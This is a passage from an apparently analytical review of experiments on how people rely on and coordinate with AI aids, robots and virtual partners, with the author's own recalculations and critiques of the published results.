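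If the errors had been independent, the teams would have done even worse, at about 36 percent, because voting amplifies errors when most members are wrong. The vote hardly changed the result, which suggests that operators tended to err on the same objects. Across all trials in dim light, where most colours were right, majority voting still improved accuracy from 84.5 percent for pairs to 89.4 percent for teams of eight.

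People's confidence was a poor guide to whether a wrong colour had misled them. Even their most confident answers were right only about 58 percent of the time on these trials. Giving more weight to confident answers raised the accuracy of teams of eight to 54.4 percent. But the best member of each team averaged 82.6 percent, so at least some people were not misled by most of the wrong colours.

The study is weaker evidence that workload increases reliance. It reports how accurate people were when the AI's cues were wrong, but only for dim light. Without the same figure for midday, it doesn't show that people followed the AI more when they could see less. They may have made more mistakes of every kind in dim light.

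The two drone studies may also share participants. Both papers describe 20 recruits, of whom 17 remained in the analysis, ten of them women, and both give the same mean age, standard deviation and ethics approval number. Either the same people took part in both studies or the later paper reused the earlier description. Neither paper cites the other. The 2026 paper also describes alternating blocks of low and high workload in its procedure, although its design section describes every block as dimly lit.

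If the same people took part in both studies, the studies are not independent evidence, and practice in one could have affected performance in the other. That would affect any comparison of the 43.5 percent accuracy on wrong cues in the 2025 study with the 50.2 percent with the fast AI in the 2026 study.

### Shared errors with and without an AI

People also make the same mistakes as each other without an AI, because some cases are hard for everyone. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) measured this in three large datasets. Three people were all wrong 39 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent when labelling images, and 2.7 times as often when judging emotions in video clips or forecasting events. An experiment on groups that share an AI therefore needs a baseline for how often people err together without it, which the drone studies lacked.

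The forecasting data also suggest that sharing information matters more than sharing a method in making forecasters wrong together. Pairs on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. Forecasters who had received the same training were no more likely to be wrong together than those with different training. The team result is only an association, since the teams may not have been formed at random.

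He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, found that AI help made medical trainees' errors less alike, although consulting the same AI might be expected to make them more alike. They randomly assigned 336 trainees to diagnose lung cancer from scans with or without AI help, then simulated committees of three that decided by majority vote. The AI diagnosed 25 of the 30 scans correctly.

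Trainees without AI help were 67.8 percent accurate individually, and their committees reached 70.5 percent. The committees would have reached 75.6 percent if their members' errors had been independent, so shared errors lowered their accuracy by about five points. Trainees who used the AI only during diagnosis were 75.5 percent accurate, and their committees reached 82.6 percent, only about two points below the level expected with independent errors.

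This is probably because the AI corrected mistakes that many trainees shared. Trainees also rejected its wrong advice two-thirds of the time, which kept its errors from spreading to everyone. A shared AI can therefore make a group's errors either more alike or less alike, depending on whether it fails on the same cases as people and how readily they reject its mistakes. When trainees had AI help only in a workshop beforehand, the loss from shared errors rose slightly, to about six points.

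Giving each person a different AI may not restore independence. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 forecasting questions to three now-old models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Some of that correlation comes from defining an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two models that answered "50 percent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors on this measure, even though their forecasts would be uninformative. Spiro also looked for signs that the models had influenced human forecasters after the launch of ChatGPT and found no significant effect, but his study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated.

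Another approach is to collect human judgements before anyone sees the AI's answer. Berger and colleagues tested a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, but it required the second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases.

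When the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than people who had seen the advice. It did better overall because the AI was usually right and the second person had no earlier answer to defend. Using it in the drone task would mean withholding the colour from the operators and having a second operator ready to judge the object before the deadline.

### Arrows in a balancing task

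When people are controlling something continuously, it is harder to tell whether they follow an AI's suggestions. Mannan, Hansen and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Combating Spatial Disorientation in a Dynamic Self-Stabilization Task Using AI Assistants*, with a task based on the disorientation that pilots and astronauts experience. Twenty people used a joystick to keep a circle of dots upright on a screen. The circle behaved like an upside-down pendulum and "crashed" if it tilted more than 60 degrees. At any moment, half of the dots jumped at random, so people could tell how fast the circle was turning but struggled to tell how far it had tilted.

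An AI assistant showed a left or right arrow when the tilt exceeded 15 degrees, or when it exceeded 12 degrees and a separate program predicted that a crash was at least 80 percent likely. Three of the five assistants had learned by trial and error in a simulation of the pendulum, and the other two had learned from recordings of people balancing. Each person used one assistant in the first session and a different one about a week later, with four people assigned to each assistant in each session.

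The researchers counted a suggestion as followed if the person pushed the joystick in the arrow's direction within 450 milliseconds. By this measure, people followed about 44 percent of suggestions. When the researchers tested the assistants on simulated pilots, they had assumed 80 percent, a figure they took from studies of other tasks.

People tended to follow the assistants they trusted less. They followed two of the trial-and-error assistants 53 and 51 percent of the time, but nobody who rated the original versions of these assistants reported high trust in them. They followed one of the assistants trained on human recordings only 32 percent of the time, though half of its users reported high trust. Each assistant had only four users, so these results are at most a hint.

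A comparison involving all 20 people suggests the same thing. Between sessions, the researchers retrained the assistants on moments when people had disagreed with them. In the second session, each person used an original assistant and then its retrained version, without knowing that it had been retrained. Seventy percent preferred the retrained version and 15 percent the original, yet people followed the retrained version about four percentage points less. Since the retrained version always came second, practice might explain both results. People may have felt more comfortable by then and needed the arrows less.

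Mannan and colleagues conclude that people are more receptive to an assistant that balances the way a person does, even if its strategy is less effective. The trust ratings and preferences somewhat support this, but the rates at which people followed the assistant do not. People may distrust an arrow and still follow it when they cannot tell which way is up and a crash seems close.

The evidence that the arrows improved balancing is also mixed. Some assistants reduced crashes, but the researchers' overall performance score did not differ significantly between unaided and assisted balancing at the start of the second session. They took this as a sign that people had not improved with practice, but it equally means that the score gave no clear evidence that assistance helped. *Bidirectional Human-AI Learning in Real-Time Disoriented Balancing* (Mannan and Krishnaswamy, 2024) later presented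 a live version of the system in which the person and the AI take turns correcting each other. Its example shows one user swinging less with the arrows on, but the paper reports no new group results.

The 44 percent figure may not measure following very well. The joystick has only two directions, so people will often push the same way as the arrow while correcting the tilt on their own. They may also follow an arrow too slowly to meet the 450-millisecond limit. Accidental matches may be more common with some assistants than with others, which could produce a difference in following rates even if everyone ignored the arrows. The researchers could check this by having the computer work out the arrows without showing them and counting how often people still push in the arrow's direction.

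## Experiments on risk-taking beside a robot or virtual partner

When the aid is an arrow or a coloured reticle, the operator has to do everything. In other experiments the partner can act too, and when it does, the person benefits without having to act. This gives people a reason to wait, but waiting is risky because the partner does not always act.

The design comes from research on diffusion of responsibility, in which people do less when someone else could act instead. For example, bystanders at an accident may each leave it to the others to call for help. Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond self-serving bias*, asked people to stop a ball rolling down a slope before it crashed off the end. In some rounds, participants believed that another person in the next room could also stop it, but a program made that person's moves. Participants reported less control over the result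 in those rounds, even when they had stopped the ball themselves. Psychologists call the feeling of having caused or controlled an outcome the sense of agency.

In *Losing Control in Social Situations* (Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues, 2018), players could stop a balloon as it swelled towards a pin. A player who stopped it lost 1 to 30 points, with smaller losses for bigger balloons. If it burst, the player lost 80 to 99 points, and if the other player stopped it, the player lost nothing. These losses imitate an emergency, where helping is inconvenient but it is worse if nobody helps. The 20 people who played in a brain scanner let an average of 10.2 of 30 balloons burst when alone, and 6.0 of 30 with the supposed partner. However, the program let the partner stop a balloon only if the person had stopped most of the shared ones so far. People who acted more therefore got more help, which makes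 the burst counts hard to interpret.

### A robot that sometimes stops the balloon

*Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency* (Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) used Cozmo, a small wheeled toy robot, as the second player. Thirty people each sat facing the robot across a screen lying flat on the table, and tapped a cube to stop the balloon. They played 60 balloons with Cozmo and 60 alone, when Cozmo moved away from its own cube and went into sleep mode.

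On 60 percent of the shared balloons, Cozmo would tap its cube once the inflation was 90 percent complete, unless the person had already acted. On the other 40 percent it did nothing. The balloon sped up at an unpredictable moment, so people could not easily stop it just short of the pin. The experimenters said that later stops would cost fewer points and that Cozmo was trying to improve its own score. These were the actual costs:

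| Size of the balloon when the person stopped it | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Up to 17% of maximum | 46–60 |
| 17–33% | 31–45 |
| 33–49% | 16–29 |
| Over 50% | 1–15 |
| Burst | 80–100 |

Within each row, the computer chose the loss at random. Players who stopped past the halfway size therefore lost about 8 points on average, whether the balloon was just over half size or about to burst. Someone playing alone gained nothing by waiting longer, although the instructions suggested otherwise.

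Leaving every balloon to Cozmo was much more expensive. A burst cost about 90 points, and 40 percent of the balloons would burst, so the average loss would be

0.4 × 90 = 36 points

If a partner acts on a share r of balloons, a person who relies on it completely loses 90(1 − r) points per balloon on average. This loss is below 8 points only if r is above about 91 percent, so a partner that acts on 60 percent of balloons is far too unreliable.

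People could also wait to see whether Cozmo tapped at 90 percent and stop the balloon themselves if it did not. If they always reacted in time, they would lose only 0.4 × 8, or 3.2 points per balloon on average. But if they were too slow on a share s of the balloons that Cozmo left to them, the average loss would rise to 3.2 + 32.8s points. Once s exceeded about 15 percent, they would lose less by stopping every balloon soon after halfway.

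### Bursts that the partner prevents

People burst 20.8 percent of balloons when playing alone and 14.3 percent when playing with the robot Cozmo. Cozmo stopped some balloons that would otherwise have burst, so the lower rate may not mean that people were more careful. The results for those balloons are censored, since nobody can see what the person would have done with them.

The published figures allow a rough correction. If Cozmo always tapped in time, every burst happened on the 40 percent of balloons where it did nothing. Since 14.3 percent of all shared balloons burst, the burst rate on those balloons would be about 36 percent (14.3 / 0.4), well above the 20.8 percent for people playing alone.

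The same correction applies to Ciardo and colleagues' second and third experiments. In the second, 30 new people played with an air pump described as old and faulty, which broke down on 60 percent of balloons at the same 90 percent point. A breakdown saved the balloon without the person losing anything. The comparison condition used a "new" pump that never failed instead of having people play alone. The third experiment had usable data from 26 people, who played with Cozmo on one day and with a human assistant on another. They could see only the assistant's hand, and the assistant followed signals through headphones to match Cozmo's schedule.

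In an earlier pilot, *Reduced Sense of Agency in Human-Robot interaction* (2018), Ciardo, De Tommaso and colleagues had 18 people play with Cozmo under the same 60 percent rule. The last two columns below are calculated from the published averages, and neither paper reports them.

| Experiment | Bursts alone | Bursts with partner | Expected with partner if people played as they did alone | Estimated rate on balloons the partner left to the person |
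|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, Cozmo | 19.5% | 13.1% | 7.8% | 33% |
| Experiment 1, Cozmo | 20.8% | 14.3% | 8.3% | 36% |
| Experiment 2, faulty pump | 10.9% | 5.7% | 4.4% | 14% |
| Experiment 3, Cozmo | 9.1% | 7.4% | 3.6% | 19% |
| Experiment 3, human | 8.3% | 8.1% | 3.3% | 20% |

In every case, people burst a larger share of the balloons the partner left to them than they did when playing alone. The increase is much clearer with Cozmo than with the pump. With Cozmo in experiment 1, it is about six times its standard error, if the two rates are treated as independent, while the increase with the pump is barely larger than its standard error.

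The correction assumes that Cozmo tapped in time. Commands reached the robot over a wireless link, and if some taps came too late, some of the bursts were balloons that Cozmo was meant to stop inflating. Cozmo would need to have been late on about one in six of the balloons people left to it to bring the 36 percent in experiment 1 down to the solo rate of 20.8 percent. The pump had no such delay because the computer stopped the inflation directly.

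If the correction is roughly right, people either waited for Cozmo or reacted more slowly because they were watching it. We can't tell which from the burst rate. Only waiting for Cozmo is reliance, but both are equally harmful when the robot does nothing.

In experiment 1, this change in behaviour seems to have used up some of the benefit of having a partner. Counting each burst as 90 points, people lost about 27 points per balloon alone and 18 with Cozmo. Had they gone on playing as they did alone, they would still have lost about 27 points on the balloons that Cozmo left to them. On the rest, Cozmo would have prevented every burst, leaving at most the 8 points per balloon that their own stops cost. The average would be

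0.4 × 26.7 + 0.6 × 8.0 = 15.5 points

or less. So people did better with the robot than without it, but worse than if they had ignored it. The same calculation for experiment 3 suggests a loss of about one point per balloon with the human partner and no clear loss with Cozmo. There is no sign of a loss with the pump.

### Late stops, slow taps and missing data

Bursts are also an imperfect measure of risk-taking, because some people mean to stop the balloon but react too late. In the pilot and experiment 1, people tapped a cube with the whole hand and burst about 20 percent of balloons when alone. In the other two experiments, they pressed a key and burst between 8 and 11 percent. The comparison is rough because different people took part, but the cube may account for up to half of the bursts in experiment 1.

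Stop points have a different bias. When the partner acts at 90 percent, any later stops go unrecorded, which lowers the average. In experiment 1, people stopped the balloon at about the same size alone (3.26 on the researchers' scale) as with Cozmo (3.22). Because the latest stops are missing, people may have tended to wait longer with Cozmo even though the averages were similar.

People stopped clearly earlier on average with the faulty pump, at 2.61 compared with 2.84 with the new pump. Ciardo and colleagues suggest that people trusted a broken pump less and took fewer risks. That may be true, but the pump's breakdowns also removed late stops, which would lower the average even if people meant to stop at the same point with both pumps. Comparing solo stops with stops on only the 24 shared balloons where the partner was never going to act would largely remove this bias, though those balloons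 would still include bursts, which hide when the person meant to stop.

Averages also hide large differences between people. On 34.6 percent of balloons, the old pump broke down before the person acted, with a standard error of 5.5 points. Among 30 people, that implies a standard deviation of about 30 points. Each person's figure had to lie between 0 and 60 percent, so the spread is about as wide as it could be. Some people must have let nearly every balloon reach the pump's breaking point, while others let almost none. The corresponding standard deviation for Cozmo in experiment 1 was only about 7 points.

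In experiment 3, people left more balloons to Cozmo (43.9 percent) than to the human assistant (36.5 percent), even though both followed the same schedule. The share that people stopped themselves should therefore be higher with the human, but the paper's results section reports 47.9 percent with the human and 56.0 percent with the robot. These two labels are probably swapped, because the percentages add up to about 100 only if the figures are exchanged, and the paper's discussion also describes people acting more often with the human.

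Ciardo and colleagues think the wireless delay may explain the difference, because Cozmo may have responded more slowly than the human. But a slower robot would give people more time to act first, so they should have left fewer balloons to it, and they left more. People may have been more willing to wait for a robot than for a person, or the sight of a human hand may have prompted them to act.

### A virtual partner online

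Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency*, moved the task online and replaced the robot with "Bobby", a virtual partner shown as a smiling emoji. People pressed the space bar to stop a growing circle before it turned red, which happened at a varying point in the last 14 percent of its growth. As before, they lost fewer points by stopping it later but lost the most if nobody stopped it. The program had Bobby act on 30 percent of shared rounds, and only after the circle had passed 80 percent of its maximum size.

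The first experiment, with 123 people in the analysis, compared playing alone with playing alongside Bobby. The second, with 102, added rounds in which Bobby watched but could not act.

| Share of rounds in which people stopped the circle | Alone | Bobby watching | Bobby able to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 82.5% | – | 68.4% |
| Second experiment | 82.5% | 83.1% | 65.6% |

People acted 14 to 17 percentage points less often when Bobby could act. Some of this drop occurred because a person cannot stop a circle that Bobby has already stopped, so not all of it can be attributed to people leaving the work to him.

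To see how much, suppose that people always intended to press the key exactly when they would have pressed it alone. On the 30 percent of rounds where Bobby was due to act, he would get there first whenever the person's press was going to come later than his. If a share f of their presses on those rounds would have come later, the action rate would fall by

0.30 × 82.5 × f = 24.7f percentage points

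without any change in behaviour. The whole drop in the first experiment would be mechanical if f were 57 percent, and the whole drop in the second if f were 69 percent. Those values are plausible in a task that rewards late presses. If f were only a third, however, about 8 points of each drop would be mechanical and the remaining 6 to 9 would reflect a change in what people did. The sizes at which people stopped the circle when alone would help to settle the matter.

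In the rounds where Bobby only watched, people acted as often as they did alone, so a partner's presence on the screen did not by itself make them hold back.

### Why people feel less in control

In all these experiments, people rated how much control they had felt over the number of points they lost. The analyses used only rounds in which the person had stopped the balloon or circle, and people knew the action was theirs because a signal on the screen showed who had acted.

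| Experiment | Scale | Alone | With partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, Cozmo | 1–8 | 6.47 | 6.21 |
| Experiment 1, Cozmo | 1–8 | 6.50 | 6.23 |
| Experiment 2, faulty pump | 1–8 | 5.82 | 5.72 |
| Experiment 3, Cozmo and human combined | 1–8 | 6.58 | 6.28 |
| Le and colleagues, first experiment | 1–100 | 68.7 | 63.5 |
| Le and colleagues, second experiment | 1–100 | 71.6 | 62.0 |

People consistently felt less in control with a partner, except with the pump. The drops were small, about 4 percent of the scale's range with Cozmo and 5 to 10 percent with Bobby. Worse results alone do not explain them, since people in experiment 1 lost slightly fewer points per successful stop with Cozmo than alone, and the analysis accounted for the number of points.

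Beyer and colleagues attribute the drop in people's sense of control to disrupted planning. A person with a partner has to consider what the partner might do, and this competes with deciding when to act. The decision feels less smooth, and people take that as a sign that they have less control. On this account the effect arises before the outcome is known, so it is not an excuse people make up after losing points. In support, they found that the drop was about the same whatever the result, and that people did not blame the partner more for bigger losses.

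The brain scans in the 2018 study support only part of this explanation. The precuneus, a region often active when people think about other minds, was more active in rounds with a partner. It was also more active in rounds where people felt less control, but that link was no longer statistically significant after correction for testing several regions. A direct test found no evidence that precuneus activity accounted for the partner's effect on people's ratings.

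A simpler explanation is that people rated their control accurately. When a partner may step in, the outcome depends partly on the partner, even in rounds where it does nothing. The faulty pump can test this explanation because it could also save the balloon. If people were only reporting that they didn't fully control the outcome, the pump should have lowered their ratings too.

Ciardo and colleagues found no significant drop with the pump, and concluded that people feel less control only beside something they treat as acting on purpose. But their evidence that the pump and the robot differ is weak. Their statistical models estimated a drop of 0.29 with Cozmo and 0.09 with the pump. The test results they report imply that the difference is less than 1.6 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

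The experiments also differed in that Cozmo visibly moved to tap a cube, whereas the pump broke down silently inside a computer program and then beeped. Only Cozmo had its own score at stake. Ciardo and colleagues acknowledge that calling the pump faulty may have made the whole set-up seem unreliable. Ratings in the pump experiment were lower even with the new pump.

In Experiment 3, Cozmo and a human lowered people's ratings by similar amounts, but the experiment cannot show that intention was the reason. A robot and a human both act, whether or not people think they mean to. *The joint Simon effect depends on perceived agency, but not intentionality* separates agency from intention in a different shared task, in which people respond to one shape and a partner seated beside them responds to another. As its title indicates, the partner's effect depended on whether people saw the partner as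 the source of the action, not on whether the action seemed intentional.

People's general impressions of the partner also did not predict the effect. In experiment 3, how humanlike, likeable or intelligent people rated Cozmo was unrelated to how much control they felt beside it. In the larger study by Le and colleagues, people's feelings of control were also not predicted by their scores on a questionnaire about the tendency to attribute human qualities to machines. These results count somewhat against the idea that people must see a mind in the partner for the effect to occur, although broad questionnaires may miss what someone thinks during a particular round.

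There is better evidence that the partner's ability to act matters. In Le and colleagues' second experiment, people rated their control at 69.7 on average when Bobby only watched, close to the 71.6 when they were alone and well above the 62.0 when he could act. An emoji was enough to produce the drop, so the partner doesn't need a physical body. The ratings fit both Beyer and colleagues' account and the simpler one, because a partner that can't act gives people nothing to plan around and takes away none of their control.

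When Bobby stopped a circle, he removed a round in which the person would have waited, so the rounds that remained may have contained more early stops that lost many points. This matters because larger losses went with lower ratings in the experiments by Beyer and Ciardo. Le and colleagues found that people who acted less often did not feel less control, but adjusting for the points lost in each round would be a more direct check.

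Researchers often connect a lower sense of agency with a lower willingness to act. *Social Agency as a continuum*, a review of how other people affect the sense of agency, links its reduction to bystanders not helping, less effort in group work and greater risk-taking. Ciardo and colleagues conclude that robots should be able to detect and respond to emergencies because people nearby may be slow to do so. The stopping task supports this only indirectly. It measured people's sense of control after they had acted, so it does not show that feeling less control made them wait. Hoping that their partner would take the loss instead would be enough to make them wait.

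### The dispute over temporal binding

Le and colleagues also measured temporal binding, the tendency to perceive an action and its result as closer together in time than they really are. Many psychologists use it to measure the sense of agency indirectly, without asking people about control, because the effect tends to be stronger when people cause the result by a voluntary action.

In each round, a tone sounded when the circle stopped, and the circle changed colour 0.6 to 1 second later in the first experiment and 0.75 to 1.25 seconds later in the second. People held down the space bar for as long as they thought this gap had lasted. The researchers divided this estimate by the true gap, so a lower ratio means stronger binding.

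In the first experiment, the average ratio was 1.10 when people watched the circle stop by itself, 0.98 when they stopped it alone and 0.91 when they stopped it when Bobby could also act. In the second, it was 0.89 alone and 0.84 with Bobby. By this measure, people had a stronger sense of agency with a partner, although they said they felt less control.

Le and colleagues suggest that a rating reflects a considered judgement about who was responsible, while binding reflects a more automatic link between an action and its effect. They propose that the link was stronger with Bobby because people could choose whether to act or leave it to him, whereas alone they had to act to avoid the worst loss.

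Other researchers doubt that binding measures agency. Le and colleagues describe some experiments that found binding when one event caused another without any intentional action, and others that found similar binding for voluntary and involuntary movements. Binding may therefore reflect a belief that one event caused another. Defenders of the measure reply that it is still a useful sign of agency if the experiment holds the causal relationship constant and varies only whether the person acted intentionally.

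That condition is partly met here. Watching a circle stop differs from stopping it oneself in both causation and movement, so the large gap between the two is weak evidence about agency in particular. Stopping the circle alone and stopping it with Bobby are better matched, since the person's key press caused the result in both. But the difference between them is much smaller, and in the first experiment the researchers' own Bayesian analysis found only "anecdotal" evidence for it.

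There is also little evidence that binding depended on Bobby's ability to act. The ratio when he only watched was 0.87, which did not differ significantly from the ratio for playing alone or the ratio for playing with an active Bobby. Le and colleagues note that it was close to the ratio for playing alone, but it was equally close to the other.

The measure was also imprecise. In the first experiment, people's estimates grew by only 80 milliseconds when the true gap grew by 400. Averaging over many people can still reveal a real difference, but impatience, a change in attention or anything else that makes people hold the key for slightly less time could look like a stronger sense of agency. The ratings are therefore better evidence about how people felt beside a partner, although they depend on how people understood the question.

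### Robots that advise on a gamble

Another group of experiments uses the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, a common laboratory test of risk-taking. Each pump adds points but makes the balloon more likely to burst, and people lose that balloon's points if it bursts before they collect. They lose no points by stopping, and the partner usually cannot stop for them, so it can only influence how much they pump through what it says or what happens to its own balloon.

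In *The robot made me do it* (Hanoch and colleagues, 2021), a robot encouraged people to keep pumping. *Customisation's impact on strengthening affective bonds and decision-making with socially assistive robots* (Ahmed, Giuliani and colleagues, 2024) cites the experiment as earlier evidence that robots can influence risk-taking. Encouragement is a request as well as a cue, so its effect differs from the one in the stopping task, where Cozmo gave no advice.

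Ahmed and colleagues tested whether people are more easily persuaded by a robot they have personalized. All 62 participants named a small humanoid robot (a NAO), adjusted its voice and lights, and decorated it with stickers and plastic parts. After the robot appeared to lose its connection, half of the participants got their own robot back and the other half got a standard one.

Everyone played 30 balloons without advice and then 30 with it. The researchers told participants that the robot had learned their style of play in the first block, but its advice was random. In the second block, people had to press a "Help" button before they could collect their points. The robot then nodded and said it would inflate the balloon, or shook its head and said it would not.

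People pumped considerably more after advice to inflate than after advice to collect, although neither kind of advice contained any information. In interviews, 42 percent thought the robot's predictions were accurate and another 27 percent thought they were partly accurate. People who kept their own robot felt more ownership of it, but they did not follow its advice noticeably more, trust it more or take more risks. However, they took longer to decide when it advised them to collect, which Ahmed and colleagues interpreted as a sign of more careful thought.

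People also pumped more on average in the block with the robot than in the block without it, but practice could explain the difference. The block without the robot always came first, and Ahmed and colleagues point out that people tend to take more risks in this task as they gain experience. The experiment therefore does not support their conclusion that a robot's mere presence greatly influences people's willingness to take risks. If half of the participants had started with the robot, the researchers could have separated its effect from that of practice.

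Random advice could also have raised the average even if the robot's presence had no effect. The researchers assumed that people would ask for help when they thought another pump would burst the balloon, and they report data that support this. At that point, advice to collect only confirms what people were about to do, while advice to inflate can persuade them to keep pumping. Even if the robot gave both kinds of advice equally often, it would therefore increase pumping overall.

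The measure is also a problem. Ahmed and colleagues say they divided the total number of pumps by the number of balloons that did not burst. If the total included pumps on burst balloons, a block with more bursts would have a higher average even if people pumped the same amount. If the total excluded those pumps, the average left out the balloons on which people had been boldest or least lucky.

### Virtual groups that take high or low risks

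In *Does the risk-taking behaviour of a group influence individual risk-taking behaviour?*, Daneshi and Brass (2025) surrounded each person with five virtual characters. People held down a key to inflate a balloon and released it to keep their points. In each round, none, one, three or all five of the characters played the same game alongside them. When characters played, they tended to stop after about 4.5 seconds in half of the rounds and after about 6 seconds in the other half. The researchers did not say whether the characters were people or programs.

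The 97 people in the analysis held on longer when more characters were playing and when the characters took greater risks. All five characters were in the room even when none of them was inflating a balloon, so the effect of their number came from their playing rather than their presence. This agrees with the result for Bobby, who made no difference when he only watched.

The longer waits are better explained by people learning something from the other balloons than by boldness alone. Daneshi and Brass allow for learning, but they interpret the waits mainly as social influence, in which playing alongside others makes people bolder. Boldness alone should produce more bursts, but people burst fewer balloons when all five characters played, and their scores rose with the number of characters.

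It was reasonable for people to follow the characters, because the instructions said that everyone's balloons were of the same quality in each round. If a character's balloon burst, that was a warning, and if several survived, that suggested it was safe to continue. More characters provided more of this information. Copying the risk-taking characters was also a good strategy, because they stopped at roughly the best time, which was about 6 seconds.

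Fewer bursts also mean less censoring of people's late stopping times, which would raise the average stopping time a little as the number of characters increased. Reduced censoring can't explain why people held on longer beside risk-taking characters than beside cautious ones, because they burst more balloons beside the risk-takers. The extra bursts suggest that people followed the risk-takers' timing even when doing so made their balloon burst. Researchers could tell people that each balloon in the room has its own, unrelated bursting point to test whether they followed the others to fit in or because they thought the others' choices were informative.

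## Experiments on steering and moving together

In the balloon and circle tasks, a single press decided the outcome of each round. When people steer or move with a partner, each partner's movements keep changing what the other has to do next. The partner's speed, reach or rhythm can therefore change how people move even if they never decide to trust it or leave work to it.

### A spacecraft with three pilots

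Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025), in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, had teams of three fly a virtual spacecraft back to Earth through a series of rings. One pilot steered left and right, another up and down, and the third controlled the speed. Each had only a partial view, and random turbulence pushed the craft off line, so the two steering pilots had to correct it constantly. A run had five easy rings, then five narrower ones, then five narrower still. It ended early if the craft hit or missed a ring, or if time ran out.

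Ten teams consisted of three people who were new to the task. The other twelve had two newcomers and "Alice", who always controlled the speed. Alice was an experimenter who knew the task well and used a voice changer, but a video introduced her as a state-of-the-art AI that could talk with the team. Every team came for three sessions at least a day apart. In some runs nobody could talk, in others the team could use only command words such as "left" and "faster", and in the rest they could speak freely.

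The paper shows the group averages only in charts, but its test statistics give the size of each gap in standard deviations, a measure of how much teams of the same kind differ from each other:

gap = √(F × (1/10 + 1/12))

Here F is the reported test statistic, which is larger when the two groups differ more relative to the spread within them.

| Measure | Teams with Alice, compared with all-human teams | Gap (standard deviations) |
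|---|---|---|
| Rings passed | Fewer | 2.1 |
| Presses by the left-right pilot | More | 2.9 |
| Presses by the up-down pilot | More | 2.6 |
| Presses by the speed pilot | About the same | 0.1 |
| How often the team spoke | Less | 0.9 |
| How long the team spoke | Less | 1.1 |
| Blink rate | Higher | 1.0 |

The steering pilots' pupils were also wider, relative to their baseline, when they flew with Alice, especially the up-down pilot's. In all-human teams, pupils widened as the craft approached a ring, narrowed just before it and widened again afterwards. These changes were much smaller with Alice. Qin and colleagues interpret the wider pupils as a sign of higher and steadier arousal. They suggest that the extra blinking reflects either lower engagement or higher mental load.

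After each session, the pilots rated their teammates' helpfulness and leadership on a three-point scale. They initially rated Alice lower than human speed pilots, but by the third session there was no significant difference. Trust in Alice also rose with each session.

The gap in rings passed, by contrast, widened over the sessions. It was 0.7 standard deviations in the first, which was not statistically significant, then 1.4 in the second and 1.6 in the third. If prejudice against AI had caused the poor performance, the gap should have been widest at the start, when people thought least of Alice.

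The gap was 1.6 standard deviations both when nobody could talk and when everyone could talk freely, so reduced communication can't be the main cause, though Qin and colleagues suggest it may have contributed. Part of the reduction came from Alice, who spoke significantly less often than human speed pilots did. Neither steering pilot's drop in how often they spoke was significant on its own.

They also conclude that an AI teammate does more harm when the task is harder. They base this on the gap being significant for the intermediate and hard rings but not for the easy ones, which doesn't show that the gaps differ from each other. Teams reached the hard rings only after passing the first ten, so the number of hard rings they passed depended partly on how they had flown earlier in the run.

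The F statistics for the three difficulty levels are hard to reconcile with the one for the total. If teams that passed more rings at one level also tended to pass more at the others, the F statistic for the total could not exceed the sum of the other three, which is 10.7, but the reported value is 23.3. If the three separate values are right, the overall gap is at most 1.4 standard deviations, which is still large.

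### What else differed between the teams

The paper's title attributes the lower performance to how people perceived their teammate, but the teams differed in several other ways. Alice was an expert, while the third pilot in the all-human teams was a novice. The experimenter had trained to play Alice consistently, whereas a novice learns alongside the others and may adjust to them. Alice also flew with a keyboard and an ordinary monitor instead of a headset and hand controller.

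Qin and colleagues ran the all-human teams in one phase and recruited new people for the teams with Alice in another. They report randomly assigning roles within teams, but do not report randomly assigning people to the two kinds of team. Any change in recruits, equipment or instructions between the phases could therefore have contributed to the gap.

They also excluded 13 of the 23 all-human teams but only one of the 13 teams with Alice. They excluded eight teams because of technical faults and the rest because someone could not complete all three sessions. A team with three people is more likely to lose one than a team with two, so the all-human teams that remained may have been unusually committed.

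The result is surprising because one would expect an expert to help a team. But an expert at controlling speed may fly faster than two beginners can steer. Telling half of the teams that the same expert is a human and the other half that it is an AI would separate the effect of the label from the effect of how the expert flies.

In a search-and-rescue task, by contrast, *When robots reshape teams* found no difference in how many victims teams identified with and without a robot teammate. The robot did not reduce trust either, but the teammates' brain activity was more synchronised. Qin and colleagues also found greater synchrony with Alice in one of four frequency bands. More synchrony is therefore not a reliable sign of worse teamwork.

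### Why the pilots pressed more

Qin and colleagues interpret the extra presses as overcompensation, in which pilots tried to make up for what they saw as Alice's shortcomings and disrupted the team's coordination. The results are evidence against distrust as the reason, because trust in Alice rose over the three sessions while the extra pressing did not decline among either the left-right pilots (1.9, 1.9 and 2.2 standard deviations) or the up-down pilots (1.7, 2.2 and 1.7). Pilots also could not take over Alice's job by pressing more, because it gave them no control over the speed.

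It is also doubtful that the extra presses caused the lower performance. For the left-right pilot, the gap in presses was larger on easy rings (2.8 standard deviations), where the teams' performance did not differ significantly, than on hard rings (1.0), where it did. The up-down pilot's results showed the same pattern. Pilots may instead have pressed more because the craft was already off course.

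The steering pilots may also have been responding to how Alice flew. The researchers counted presses in the four seconds around each ring. If Alice flew faster than human speed pilots, the craft covered more distance in those four seconds, and the steering pilots had to make more corrections in that time. Alice pressed her controls about as often as human speed pilots did, but a long press counted the same as a short tap, so their speeds may still have differed. The paper does not compare the speeds of the two kinds of team, so this explanation remains possible.

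The pilots might also have found Alice harder to predict. In *Teaming with AI*, a short follow-up, Qin and Sajda trained a model to predict one pilot's next control action from the other pilots' earlier behaviour and bodily signals. All-human teams whose actions were easier to predict performed better. This fits the idea that predictability helps coordination, but teams that fly well may also be easier to predict because they make fewer sudden corrections.

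### Following a slower partner

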